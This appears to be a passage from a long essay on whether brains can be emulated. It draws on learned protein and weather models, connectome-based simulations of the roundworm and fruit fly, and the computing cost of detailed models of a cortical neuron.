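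These are good reasons to doubt that the brain contains a program that someone could extract and run elsewhere. They are weaker reasons to think that a model must include molecules, since engineers can describe neuromorphic chips, like Hinton's mortal computers, by their voltages. The claim that the mind never has to run on new hardware is also not quite true, since each generation's genes have to produce a working brain from new and imperfect materials.

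McLean sets three conditions for a coarse description of the brain to count as its software:

1. It is simple enough to run in real time on an ordinary digital computer that fits on the Earth.
2. It is causally closed, meaning that its past states predict its future states without help from any lower-level detail.
3. It encodes everything about the person's conscious experience.

McLean writes about consciousness, but the first two conditions also apply to behaviour. The third, applied to behaviour, would require the description to include everything that affects what the person does. The second condition is what Rosas and colleagues call being self-contained, and it is what Hanson claims when he says that the rule h works without r.

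McLean doubts that anything meets all three. A description of spikes alone would be simple enough, but spikes depend on much else, including glia, blood flow and small changes in temperature. His main example is ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. ATP also takes part in signalling between cells, and it breaks down into a substance that suppresses spikes and makes animals sleepy. Inside the neuron, it helps to control how the cell responds to its next input and how much transmitter it releases. McLean thinks an average level of ATP might not be enough to predict all this. But modelling ATP's movements in detail would mean including the other factors that affect them, and the description would soon stop being simple.

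One reader replied that no interesting system is causally closed. The reader's own laptop had a wiring fault that affected its behaviour, yet nobody would include that fault in a model of a laptop. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees, and said the brain has less of it than people tend to assume. Another reader suggested that changes in ATP might be noise that the brain's redundancy absorbs, or that a little extra code could stand in for them. McLean conceded that the case for any single mechanism is tenuous, but argued that there are so many mechanisms that at least one probably matters.

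If closure comes in degrees, the relevant quantities are the error each omission causes and the computation needed to put the detail back. McLean gives neither figure for ATP, but the computation is easy to estimate roughly. If a model keeps one ATP level for each of 10^11 neurons and uses ten operations per millisecond to update each level, it needs 10^15 FLOP/s for ATP, a ten-thousandth of the roadmap's corrected figure for point neurons. Keeping a separate level in each of 10^15 compartments would take 10^19 FLOP/s and double the roadmap's total. The computation would become infeasible only if the model had to follow individual ATP molecules, and a long list of ATP's functions is not evidence that it must.

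### Proteins

In his second post, Lee accepted that readers had mostly good reasons to dislike the weather example and turned to proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists knew the parts and understood the chemistry fairly well, but Lee wrote that the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein "within our lifetimes". The general problem is NP-hard, which means that in the worst cases the time needed by every known exact method grows extremely fast with the length of the chain. Lee thought a brain might be just as intractable, even for someone with a perfect scan and complete knowledge of neurons.

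Less than ten years later, in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the protein shapes in an international blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments determine them. Its neural network takes a few minutes on a single graphics chip for a protein of ordinary length. The traditional method, molecular dynamics, calculates the forces between all the atoms and updates their positions about every two femtoseconds of simulated time, so simulating one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. In 2011 the company D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of twelve proteins this way on Anton, a supercomputer built for the purpose. The longest had 80 amino acids, while many human proteins have several hundred.

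Lee's readers had already found the flaw in the argument from NP-hardness. NP-hardness concerns the hardest possible cases, and one reader doubted that nature solves those either. The same reader added that the time needed to simulate a biological process grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. The only difficulty is how much computation each atom requires, as in the roadmap's estimate of 10^43 FLOP/s for simulating individual molecules. Lee accepted that worst cases might not be typical, but noted that even a few hundred amino acids took an enormous amount of computing power. That was true of simulation, but AlphaFold avoids this computation because it is a learned surrogate, a network trained to predict the outcome without stepping through the physics.

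For the same reason, AlphaFold's approach would not produce a brain emulation. Its developers trained it on the roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over half a century, and it also uses the sequences of related proteins. It predicts a protein's final shape without following the chain as it folds. The equivalent for a person would be a simulation, not an emulation, like the language model trained on a diary. There is also no comparable archive of training data for any individual.

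### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting, Lee's original example, has turned out in a similar way. A conventional forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of motion in short time steps. A learned model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state several hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a physics-based model and a learned model, AIFS, side by side since February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS beats the physics-based model for the vast majority of variables and forecast lengths. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower for forecasts of up to 15 days. AIFS is also much better at predicting the tracks of tropical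 cyclones, though it tends to underestimate their strength.

In July 2025 the centre added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time, to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2025) reports that it runs over ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. The comparison somewhat overstates the learned model's advantage, because its grid points are 31 kilometres apart instead of 9, which gives it only about a twelfth as many at each height.

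The American weather agency, NOAA, has also put learned models into service. TechSpot reports that one produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes using 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart, although such savings exclude the energy used for training. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that a mixed set of learned and physics-based forecasts consistently beat either kind alone in early tests.

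Learned weather forecasts still depend on physics-based models. According to *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), ECMWF trained its 51-forecast system on data for 1979 to 2017 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made by fitting a physics-based model to observations. It then refined the system on more recent output from its own physics-based model. Each day's forecast also starts from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather.

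Purely learned weather models don't reproduce the atmosphere's internal steps either. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned models with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts from a single starting date in June 2021. In the atmosphere, energy passes on balance from smaller to larger motions. The three purely learned models had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not show the expected transfer between scales. NeuralGCM, which solves the physical equations for large-scale winds and uses a neural network for smaller processes, did show it.

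Chen and colleagues also looked for the butterfly effect, in which tiny errors grow very fast at small scales and then spread to larger ones. In NeuralGCM, forecasts initially differed far too little at small scales, and the differences did not grow. The other three models are harder to judge because their forecasts differed as much as they could at a scale of 400 kilometres from the start.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They tested this idea on a toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables linked to 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on every variable at every time step showed something like it, but their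 forecasts were about seven times worse.

The same thing happens in Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei that comes in versions with different time steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days. They also trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it remained useful 6.5 days into the past. The physical equations can't be run backwards like this. Friction and similar processes smooth out small differences as time runs forwards, so in reverse they amplify every small error until the calculation becomes unusable.

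Lee had assumed that leaving out detail can only make a model worse. In these models, leaving it out improves forecasts of the large-scale weather, because errors grow fastest in the omitted motions and the network has learned the average effect of those motions on everything else. Although the atmosphere has no clean gap between large and small scales, a coarse model predicts its large-scale course well for about nine days. A coarse description can therefore be good enough for some purposes in a system without complete separation of scales, provided that someone has the records needed to learn it.

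### Copies, substitutes and wrong rules

An emulated person does not have to do exactly what the original would have done, whereas a weather forecast fails if it puts a storm in the wrong place. A reader of *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* expected an upload to diverge from its original eventually, and did not mind if it chose porridge over cornflakes three months later. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly ask only that a model follow a course the brain might have taken.

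This resolves the problem of small errors in the starting state, but not of errors in the rules. A weather model with a wrong rule for clouds will produce the wrong climate however accurately it starts. Similarly, an emulation whose neurons tire slightly too quickly could end up with a different temperament, or with seizures. Lee's worry about simplified models of neurons is a worry about rules, and the success of AlphaFold and AIFS doesn't remove it. He is also right that nature comes without a specification, but it doesn't follow that a natural system must be intractable to predict.

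A weaker form of Hanson's premise is still plausible. Evolved signal processors don't have to decouple, but those that have faced varied conditions probably do to some degree, and only experiments on neurons can show how far. If neurons do decouple, an emulation could follow spikes from cell to cell and use a trained network as a surrogate for the chemistry and electricity within each cell, much as NeuralGCM uses one for small-scale weather. This would still be an emulation at the level of neurons. Training the network would require known answers for each type of cell, which a laboratory can record, rather than for a whole person.

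Hanson also asks for less than Lee assumes. He wants machines that can replace people in most of the economy, and says that the equivalent of human brains on mild drugs would be good enough. That makes an adequate emulation easier to build, but it also removes much of the reason to build one, since employers have little reason to care whether a machine copies a brain. In the comments under Hanson's reply, Lee wrote that if human-like AI ever came, he expected people to build it by working out what the brain does at a high level and writing new software to do the same. For proteins and weather, engineers did not need even a new high-level theory, because they had enough recorded answers to train models on.

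## The roundworm and the fruit fly: what a wiring diagram can run

Neither Lee nor Hanson could point to a working model of a whole brain when they argued, but two small animals now allow a partial test. Biologists have mapped which neurons connect to which in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and in the fruit fly. A modeller can therefore connect simple model neurons (point neurons, level 4 on the Oxford roadmap) in the same pattern, run them, and compare the result with a living animal. If the point neurons behave like the real ones, much of the chemistry inside each cell may be safe to leave out.

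Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that simulating the roundworm was still an open problem in 2025, although the worm looks like an easier case than the fly. It has only 302 neurons, with about 7,000 connections between them, according to Discover's *We're This Close To Reverse Engineering A Nervous System* (2023). The biologist John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system in 1986. In 2011 the researcher David Dalrymple, who was trying to simulate the worm, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. A model of the fly's brain, with over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, correctly predicts many of the neurons that make a fly start to feed.

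### What the worm's map leaves out

An electron microscope shows where two neurons meet and how many synapses they share, but not how strongly one affects the other or whether that effect is excitatory or inhibitory. Modellers usually infer which it is from the genes each neuron uses, but many worm neurons send both kinds of signal to the same partner. The neuron AFD, for example, can inhibit its neighbour AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but in living worms it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a short protein that acts as a signal.

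Most of the worm's neurons also work without spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and the amount of transmitter they release changes with it. A modeller can treat a spike as all or nothing, but modelling graded signals requires the whole curve relating one cell's voltage to its effect on the next, and the wiring diagram doesn't include that curve.

The wiring diagram also has a gap where neuropeptides are concerned. Neurons release many of them away from synapses, and they diffuse to whichever neurons have a matching receptor, so the diagram may show no connection between sender and receiver. The Transmitter's *Plugging invisible gaps in the synaptic connectome* reports that critics of the wiring diagram partly blame this gap for the difficulty of explaining the worm's behaviour. In 2023 Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues mapped the worm's peptide signalling and found a dense network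 with no single centre, which also reaches circuits that are isolated in the synaptic wiring.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals spread through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons become active under purple light and glow more brightly when active. Coloured markers identified each neuron. They held each worm still under a microscope, activated one neuron for up to half a second, recorded the others for 30 seconds, and then moved on to the next neuron. Data from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

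Randi and colleagues then built a model to predict these responses from the wiring diagram. They took connection strengths from synapse counts and signs from gene activity, stimulated each model neuron in turn, and let the signal spread along every route. Neuron pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But R², a measure of fit, was below zero, which means the model's predictions fitted the data worse than predicting the average response for every pair.

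Wrong strengths and signs might have explained this, so the researchers used a computer to find the values that best matched the measurements, without adding connections missing from the map. The fit improved but remained poor.

Part of the remaining gap came from neuropeptides. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts the release of neuropeptides and some other signals outside synapses. Fewer pairs responded, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better. The team found 53 pairs that responded in ordinary worms but reliably failed to respond in the mutants. A neuron called RID has only a few weak synapses onto other cells, yet stimulating it activated three types of neuron that the wiring model predicted would not respond. These responses shrank or vanished in the mutants. Some peptide signals took effect in under a second, so a modeller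 can't treat them merely as a slow background influence.

The experiment has weaknesses. The engineered worms crawled at a fifth of the normal speed or less, so their signals may differ from a healthy worm's. The wiring model also relies on assumptions about timing that could be wrong. But some mismatches are visible without any model, since a large fraction of the neuron pairs that share a synapse reliably showed no response.

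The measurements also produced a better model than the map did. For each response, Randi and colleagues fitted a kernel k, a curve that describes how the first neuron's recent activity, x, contributes to the second's, y:

y(t) = Σ k(s) × x(t − s), summed over the delays s

A network of these kernels has less biological detail than the wiring model, but it better predicted which neurons are active together in unstimulated worms. Each kernel combines every route from one neuron to the other, so the network contains no separate synapses, ion channels or peptides.

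### Worm models and what they reproduce

The best-known attempt to simulate the worm is OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011. *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that calculates the voltages of neurons and muscles, modeling them down to the level of ion channels. A second program turns the muscles' activity into forces on a simulated body in fluid or gel. In the 2018 version, the developers still set the neurons' activity by hand, and the body sent no signals back to the neurons. The model could turn a pattern of neural activity into movement, but couldn't generate the pattern from the wiring.

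Sarma and colleagues found that recordings existed for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, so they filled the gaps with data on related channels from other species. OpenWorm's design document *DD002* sets the goal of running all 302 neurons in one simulation, with crawling emerging from their activity.

BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team in China published in December 2024, does have a closed loop. According to the National Biomedical Imaging Center, where Ma works, the model connects a simulated brain, body and environment, and reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards an attractive substance. *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, which the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) reposted, describes a simulated brain with 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, those that published studies had linked to sensing and movement. Each neuron is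 a compartment model, which is more detailed than anything at level 4.

Even with that detail, the network showed realistic activity only after the team adjusted the strengths and signs of its connections. Dividing a neuron into compartments captures how voltage moves within the cell, but not how strongly the cell affects its neighbours. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) concludes that BAAIWorm models one type of behaviour and is not a digital twin of the whole nervous system.

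*Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* presents modWorm, a model that uses the worm's complete connectome and feeds the body's posture back to the neurons. The simulated worm crawls forwards or backwards when a user stimulates the appropriate neurons or pushes on the body. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, models a core group of neurons involved in switching between forward and backward movement. Without stimulation, the simulated neurons settle into a state that favours moving forwards, in line with earlier findings about the worm's network.

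*Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (September 2026) presents a model that uses the wiring to derive groups of neurons that act together. These groups differ from the six that other researchers had found in Randi's atlas. The model omits signalling outside synapses, among other things.

These models are short of measurements, not computing power. An ordinary laptop could run 302 point neurons, and *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) moves a small worm simulation onto an experimental brain-inspired chip. The existing measurements mostly come from different worms, which makes it hard to combine one animal's wiring with another's activity.

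### A fly brain made of point neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the 127,400 neurons in a checked version of FlyWire, a map of an adult female fly's brain. All the model's neurons are identical. Each has a voltage v and an input g, which follow three rules:

- T × dv/dt = g − (v − V_rest)
- τ × dg/dt = −g
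- g_i increases by w_ji whenever neuron j fires

Under the first rule, the voltage drifts towards the sum of its resting value, −52 millivolts, and the input at that moment, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. The second makes the input fade with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The third adds the effect of each incoming spike after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to the resting value, and inputs have no effect on it for 2.2 milliseconds.

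The weight w_ji comes from the map:

w_ji = (+1 or −1) × (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 millivolts

The sign depends on the sending neuron's transmitter, which software had predicted from microscope images of its synapses. Shiu and colleagues assumed that neurons using GABA or glutamate inhibit all their partners and that all other neurons excite theirs. They tuned only the 0.275 millivolts, choosing it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar sensors made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire, so a few miscounted synapses rarely matter.

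By the roadmap's arithmetic, simulating 50 million synapses takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which is little for a modern graphics chip. Simulating one second of the fly's brain activity took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

### Testing the fly model's predictions

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube through which it feeds. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection weights, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

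They then compared the model with living flies, using light to switch chosen types of neuron on or off. The table also includes results from their earlier experiments.

| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Which known sugar-sensitive cell types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Which of these make MN9 fire when switched on | 8 of 10 |
| Which of 106 cell types in the feeding region extend the proboscis | 101 of 106 |
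| Which neurons flies need to respond normally to water | 5 of 6 |
| Which neurons flies can lose without affecting that response | 4 of 5 |

Of the 164 testable predictions from Shiu's model, 91% were correct. The screen of 106 cell types raises this figure, because only 14 of the types moved the proboscis and a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87% on the screen. Shiu's model did better, identifying 10 of the 14 with one false positive. Outside the screen, 84% of its predictions were correct.

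The most convincing results were unexpected. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was strong, and both predictions held in living flies. Two groups of touch sensors in the antennae also connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate this neuron strongly, and recordings confirmed it. Counting direct synapses would have given the wrong answer, probably because the second group also activates neurons that inhibit the target.

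The model missed the role of a cell type called Phantom, which triggers feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to inhibit. The model also missed the role of another type, Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, and when they disrupted peptide production in those cells, flies responded as if Usnea had been switched off.

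The model tolerates errors in synapse strength much better than systematic errors in sign. Making every synapse 30% weaker or stronger lowered the accuracy only to 85% or 88%. Treating glutamate as excitatory stopped the model from suppressing feeding in response to bitter tastes and raised the false alarms in the screen from 1% to 16%.

Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. For two short circuits with well-known inputs and outputs, the model predicts which neurons affect the output and whether they increase or decrease it. Nobody has shown that it predicts the activity of the whole brain.

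### Training the unknown settings

Shiu's model gives every synapse the same strength. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to find better values without recording any neurons. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Many of these neurons have graded voltages, like the worm's, so the model has no spikes:

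T_i × dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_rest,i + Σ w_ij × max(0, V_j)

Each weight w_ij is again a sign multiplied by a synapse count and a strength per synapse. The sign and the count came from data, but the strengths, resting voltages and response times T were unknown. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that cells of the same type share the same values, which left only 734 numbers to find. They found these numbers by training the network to detect motion in clips from an animated film, using standard neural network methods.

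Although the training used no recordings, the resulting neurons resembled real ones. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to darkening, and the ten best networks together predicted this correctly for all 32. They also correctly identified T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors, as sensitive to the direction of motion. With random settings, the same wiring still predicted the responses to brightness well, but not the responses to direction. The connectome and its signs were therefore enough to predict responses to brightness, but predicting responses to direction also required knowing what the circuit is for.

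Lee had argued that an emulator would lack this knowledge. Biologists have it for motion detection in flies because they have studied the subject for decades. For most circuits in a human brain, nobody could write down a suitable training task.

### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and then eats. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, a repost of the company's announcement, attributes these behaviours to the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics. It also gives the brain model's accuracy as 95%, which matches the model's score in the screen of 106 cell types. The model's overall score is 91%.

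Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more cautious. Shiu, who had become the company's head of engineering, and four colleagues connected his 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, an earlier simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body touches or tastes into activity in the brain's sensory neurons, runs the brain, and passes a few of its outputs to the body.

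These outputs come from a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands out of the brain, and from motor neurons such as MN9. Two types of descending neuron set which way the fly turns, another sets its forward speed, and others start grooming. The company's engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate recorded fly behaviour, then compute the leg movements. The brain model computes when to groom or eat and how fast to walk, but not how to take a step. Eon compares this to predicting a car's course from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

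The program runs Lappalainen's visual model and passes its activity to the brain, but Eon calls these signals somewhat "decorative" because they hardly affect what the fly does.

The simulated fly cannot learn either, because the weights in Shiu's model never change. Eon acknowledges that learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. The simulation therefore falls well short of the roadmap's stricter standards for an emulation.

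Critics objected mainly to the word "upload". Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, who worked on the visual model, said in The Transmitter's article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might produce a walking fly if engineers connected it to the body in this way. He said that because Eon hadn't published the details, nobody could tell whether its model was more accurate than a random one.

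The neuroscientist Bing Brunton and colleagues demonstrated the problem by attaching a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. This "digital sphinx" walked realistically, although worms have no legs. The worm's connections stayed fixed throughout, so all the learning took place in the added network.

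Realistic walking is therefore no evidence that the brain behind it is realistic. This criticism applies to the legs in Eon's video more than to the decisions to groom and eat. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested checking whether a randomly wired connectome could produce the same behaviour. A similar check already existed for feeding, where Shiu's shuffled networks failed to activate MN9 in 99 of 100 runs. But that tested the brain alone, and Eon has not reported such a check for the complete virtual fly. Shiu told the Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly was not a full copy, and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

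Kenneth Hayworth, who works on fly connectomes and supports preserving human brains for future emulation, called the video misleading in a statement on X. He thinks the field mainly lacks a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that completing one could take many years or even decades.

### Maps that include the nerve cord

Shiu's brain map does not include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so Eon's controllers stand in for it. Newer maps do include it. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that it has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The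 map traces connections from the senses to the motor neurons, and comparing it with maps of females will begin to show how much individual flies differ.

A similar map of a female came out in *Nature* in June 2026. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the neurons controlling a body part get their strongest input from sensors in the same part, and that the central brain only weakly influences these local loops. These findings come from simulating how signals would spread through the wiring, so they still need testing in living flies. If they hold, the circuits that Eon replaced with trained controllers produce much of the fly's behaviour.

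With the cord mapped, modellers can try to do without such controllers. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026) reports behaviour from an untrained network of this kind. Eon lists adding the nerve cord as a possible next step. The cord's wiring diagram lacks the same information as the brain's, including the strengths of its synapses.

### Different settings, same rhythm

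These unknown settings are hard to work out from an animal's behaviour, because very different settings can produce the same activity. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed this in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), using a model of a small circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. In the model, three neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order.

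Prinz and colleagues simulated about 20 million versions of this circuit, all with the same wiring but with different mixes of ion channels in each neuron and different synapse strengths. About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range biologists had measured in real animals. Some of these did so with very different channel mixes and synapse strengths. Biologists call this parameter degeneracy.

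Any of the 450,000 versions will therefore produce a typical lobster rhythm, but copying a particular lobster requires finding the right version, and recording the animal's rhythm won't identify it. The choice matters because two versions that match under ordinary conditions may respond differently to heat, a hormone or the loss of a synapse. On the roadmap's scale of success, behaviour typical of the species is much easier to reach than a copy of one individual.

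Lappalainen and colleagues met the same problem in a much larger circuit. They trained 50 networks with identical wiring and got a variety of settings. In real flies, a cell type called T4c detects upward motion. The networks fell into three groups: T4c preferred upward motion in one, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in the third. The correct group did best on the training task, so ranking the networks by performance helped to identify it, but its average error was only about 1% lower than that of the worst group.

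A single well-chosen measurement removed much of the ambiguity. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the networks in which T4c preferred upward motion, two of the neurons that feed into T4c also had the right properties. Zanichelli and colleagues note that passively recording a brain often isn't enough to determine a model's settings, and they recommend stimulating or silencing chosen neurons, as Randi's team did in the worm. Such experiments need a living brain and access to individual cells, so they would be very hard to do in a person.

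Degeneracy partly helps emulation. If many settings produce the same rhythm, an emulation can reproduce it without getting every channel and synapse exactly right. This supports Hanson's view that a working brain tolerates a lot of variation in its parts. But a person's memories and skills probably depend on settings that differ between people, and a model can't replace those with typical values.

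### Why the wiring goes further in the fly

The results for the two animals differ partly because the tests differed. Randi and colleagues measured how strongly one neuron responds to another in thousands of pairs from the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two circuits that biologists already knew well. The worm's wiring did give some indication of which responses would be large, so it would look better on an easier test. Researchers have already documented mismatches between wiring and function in flies, and the fly's wiring would probably look worse on a harder test. Nobody has yet made an equivalent of Randi's atlas for a whole fly brain.

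The animals' biology probably matters too. By the published counts, a fly neuron averages roughly 400 synaptic connections and a worm neuron about 23, so errors in individual synapses are more likely to cancel out in the fly. In the worm, the shortest wired routes from RID to the three cell types it activates all rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped animals. The worm also has so few neurons that some have several functions. The neuron AVJ, for example, seems to have a role in egg-laying and in both forward and backward movement. Randi and colleagues add that signalling by diffusion may particularly suit such a small body.

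The results for feeding and grooming suggest that level 4 is enough for some short circuits, where a sensation leads to a simple action through neurons that mostly spike. The results for Phantom and Usnea suggest that the simplest version of level 4 fails in circuits that are always active or rely on neuropeptides. A modeller could give point neurons some background activity without moving to a finer level.

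The worm's results are weaker evidence for finer detail than they seem. They show that a wiring diagram is an incomplete level 4 model because it lacks many of the signs, strengths and peptide links such a model needs. Randi's kernels predicted the worm's activity better than the wiring diagram did, without representing anything inside the cells. BAAIWorm's connections still had to be fitted even though it modelled neurons as compartments.

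Including neuropeptides need not take much computation either. Even if a peptide link connected every worm neuron to every other, the model would gain only about 91,000 connections, which would take roughly 10^9 FLOP/s by the roadmap's arithmetic for level 4. The same method would be impractical for a human brain, where 10^11 neurons form 10^22 pairs. A model could instead track the average concentration of each peptide in small regions of tissue, provided that neurons respond to the average. Mammals also use neuropeptides, but Randi and colleagues point out that larger brains might limit how fast and how far these signals spread.

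## One cortical neuron: how much of it must be computed

The fly model reduced every neuron to a point and BAAIWorm divided each one into compartments, but neither project measured how much of a cell's behaviour a simpler model loses. Researchers have studied this loss closely for a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. Pyramidal cells are the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex. In 2011 Etay Hay and colleagues published a detailed model of the layer 5 cell, which others now use as a benchmark.

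### From a point to 639 compartments

The simplest common model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the type used in the fly model. Its general equation is:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I(t)

I is the current from the synapses and R is the membrane's resistance. As in the fly, the voltage V leaks back towards its resting value, and the program resets it whenever it reaches the threshold for a spike. The equation has no term for where on the cell a synapse sits, so a hundred inputs on one branch have the same effect as a hundred scattered over the whole cell.

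Here the modeller adds the spike by hand. In the Hodgkin-Huxley equations it arises from the flow of sodium and potassium through ion channels:

C × dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the capacitance, the charge needed to change the voltage by a given amount. Each of the last three terms is a current. It equals the conductance g with every channel open, times the fraction of channels that are open, times the gap between V and the voltage E at which that current stops. A sodium channel conducts only when three activation gates and one inactivation gate are all open. If m and h are the probabilities that a gate of each kind is open, the fraction of open channels is m³h. A potassium channel has four identical gates, which gives n⁴, and the leak channels (L) are always open. Each gate follows a rule of this form:

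dm/dt = α_m(V) × (1 − m) − β_m(V) × m

Closed gates open at rate α and open gates close at rate β, and both rates depend on the voltage. The sodium activation gates react fastest. A small rise in voltage opens some of them, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further. About a millisecond later the inactivation gates close, the potassium channels open, and the voltage falls.

Hay's model applies equations like these to 639 compartments, with 12 types of ion channel. Each compartment k also exchanges current with its neighbours:

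C × dV_k/dt = (channel and synapse currents in k) + G × (V_k−1 − V_k) + G × (V_k+1 − V_k)

Joseph Carlsmith compares how much computation such models need in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. He uses Izhikevich's counts, in which an integrate-and-fire neuron takes about 5 operations per millisecond, or 5,000 FLOP/s, and one Hodgkin-Huxley compartment takes 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the totals are 5 × 10^14 and 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the choice of model alone changes the result 240-fold. With 639 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron, the total is 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

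None of these totals includes the work of adding up the input from synapses. If a program updates every synapse each millisecond, as in the roadmap, that work takes about 10^19 FLOP/s, and the difference between the first two models barely affects the total. The choice of model matters more in an event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Carlsmith estimates that between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach synapses in a human brain each second. At one operation per spike, the synapses could take much less computation than the Hodgkin-Huxley equations.

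### A deep network in place of the cell

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; published in *Neuron* in 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained an artificial neural network to replace Hay's model. They put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each of the model's 639 compartments, 1,278 inputs in all. They fed these synapses random spikes at constantly changing rates and recorded the voltage and spikes at the cell body. The simulated cell fired about once a second. From the same input spikes, the network learned to predict, for each millisecond, the voltage and whether the cell would fire.

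They tried many designs, and the one that worked was a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units each. Each layer applies learned filters to a sliding window of recent activity.

The spike predictions were scored by AUC, which here is the probability that the network gives a higher chance of a spike to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The seven-layer network scored 0.9911, and its voltage predictions had a typical error of 0.71 millivolts.

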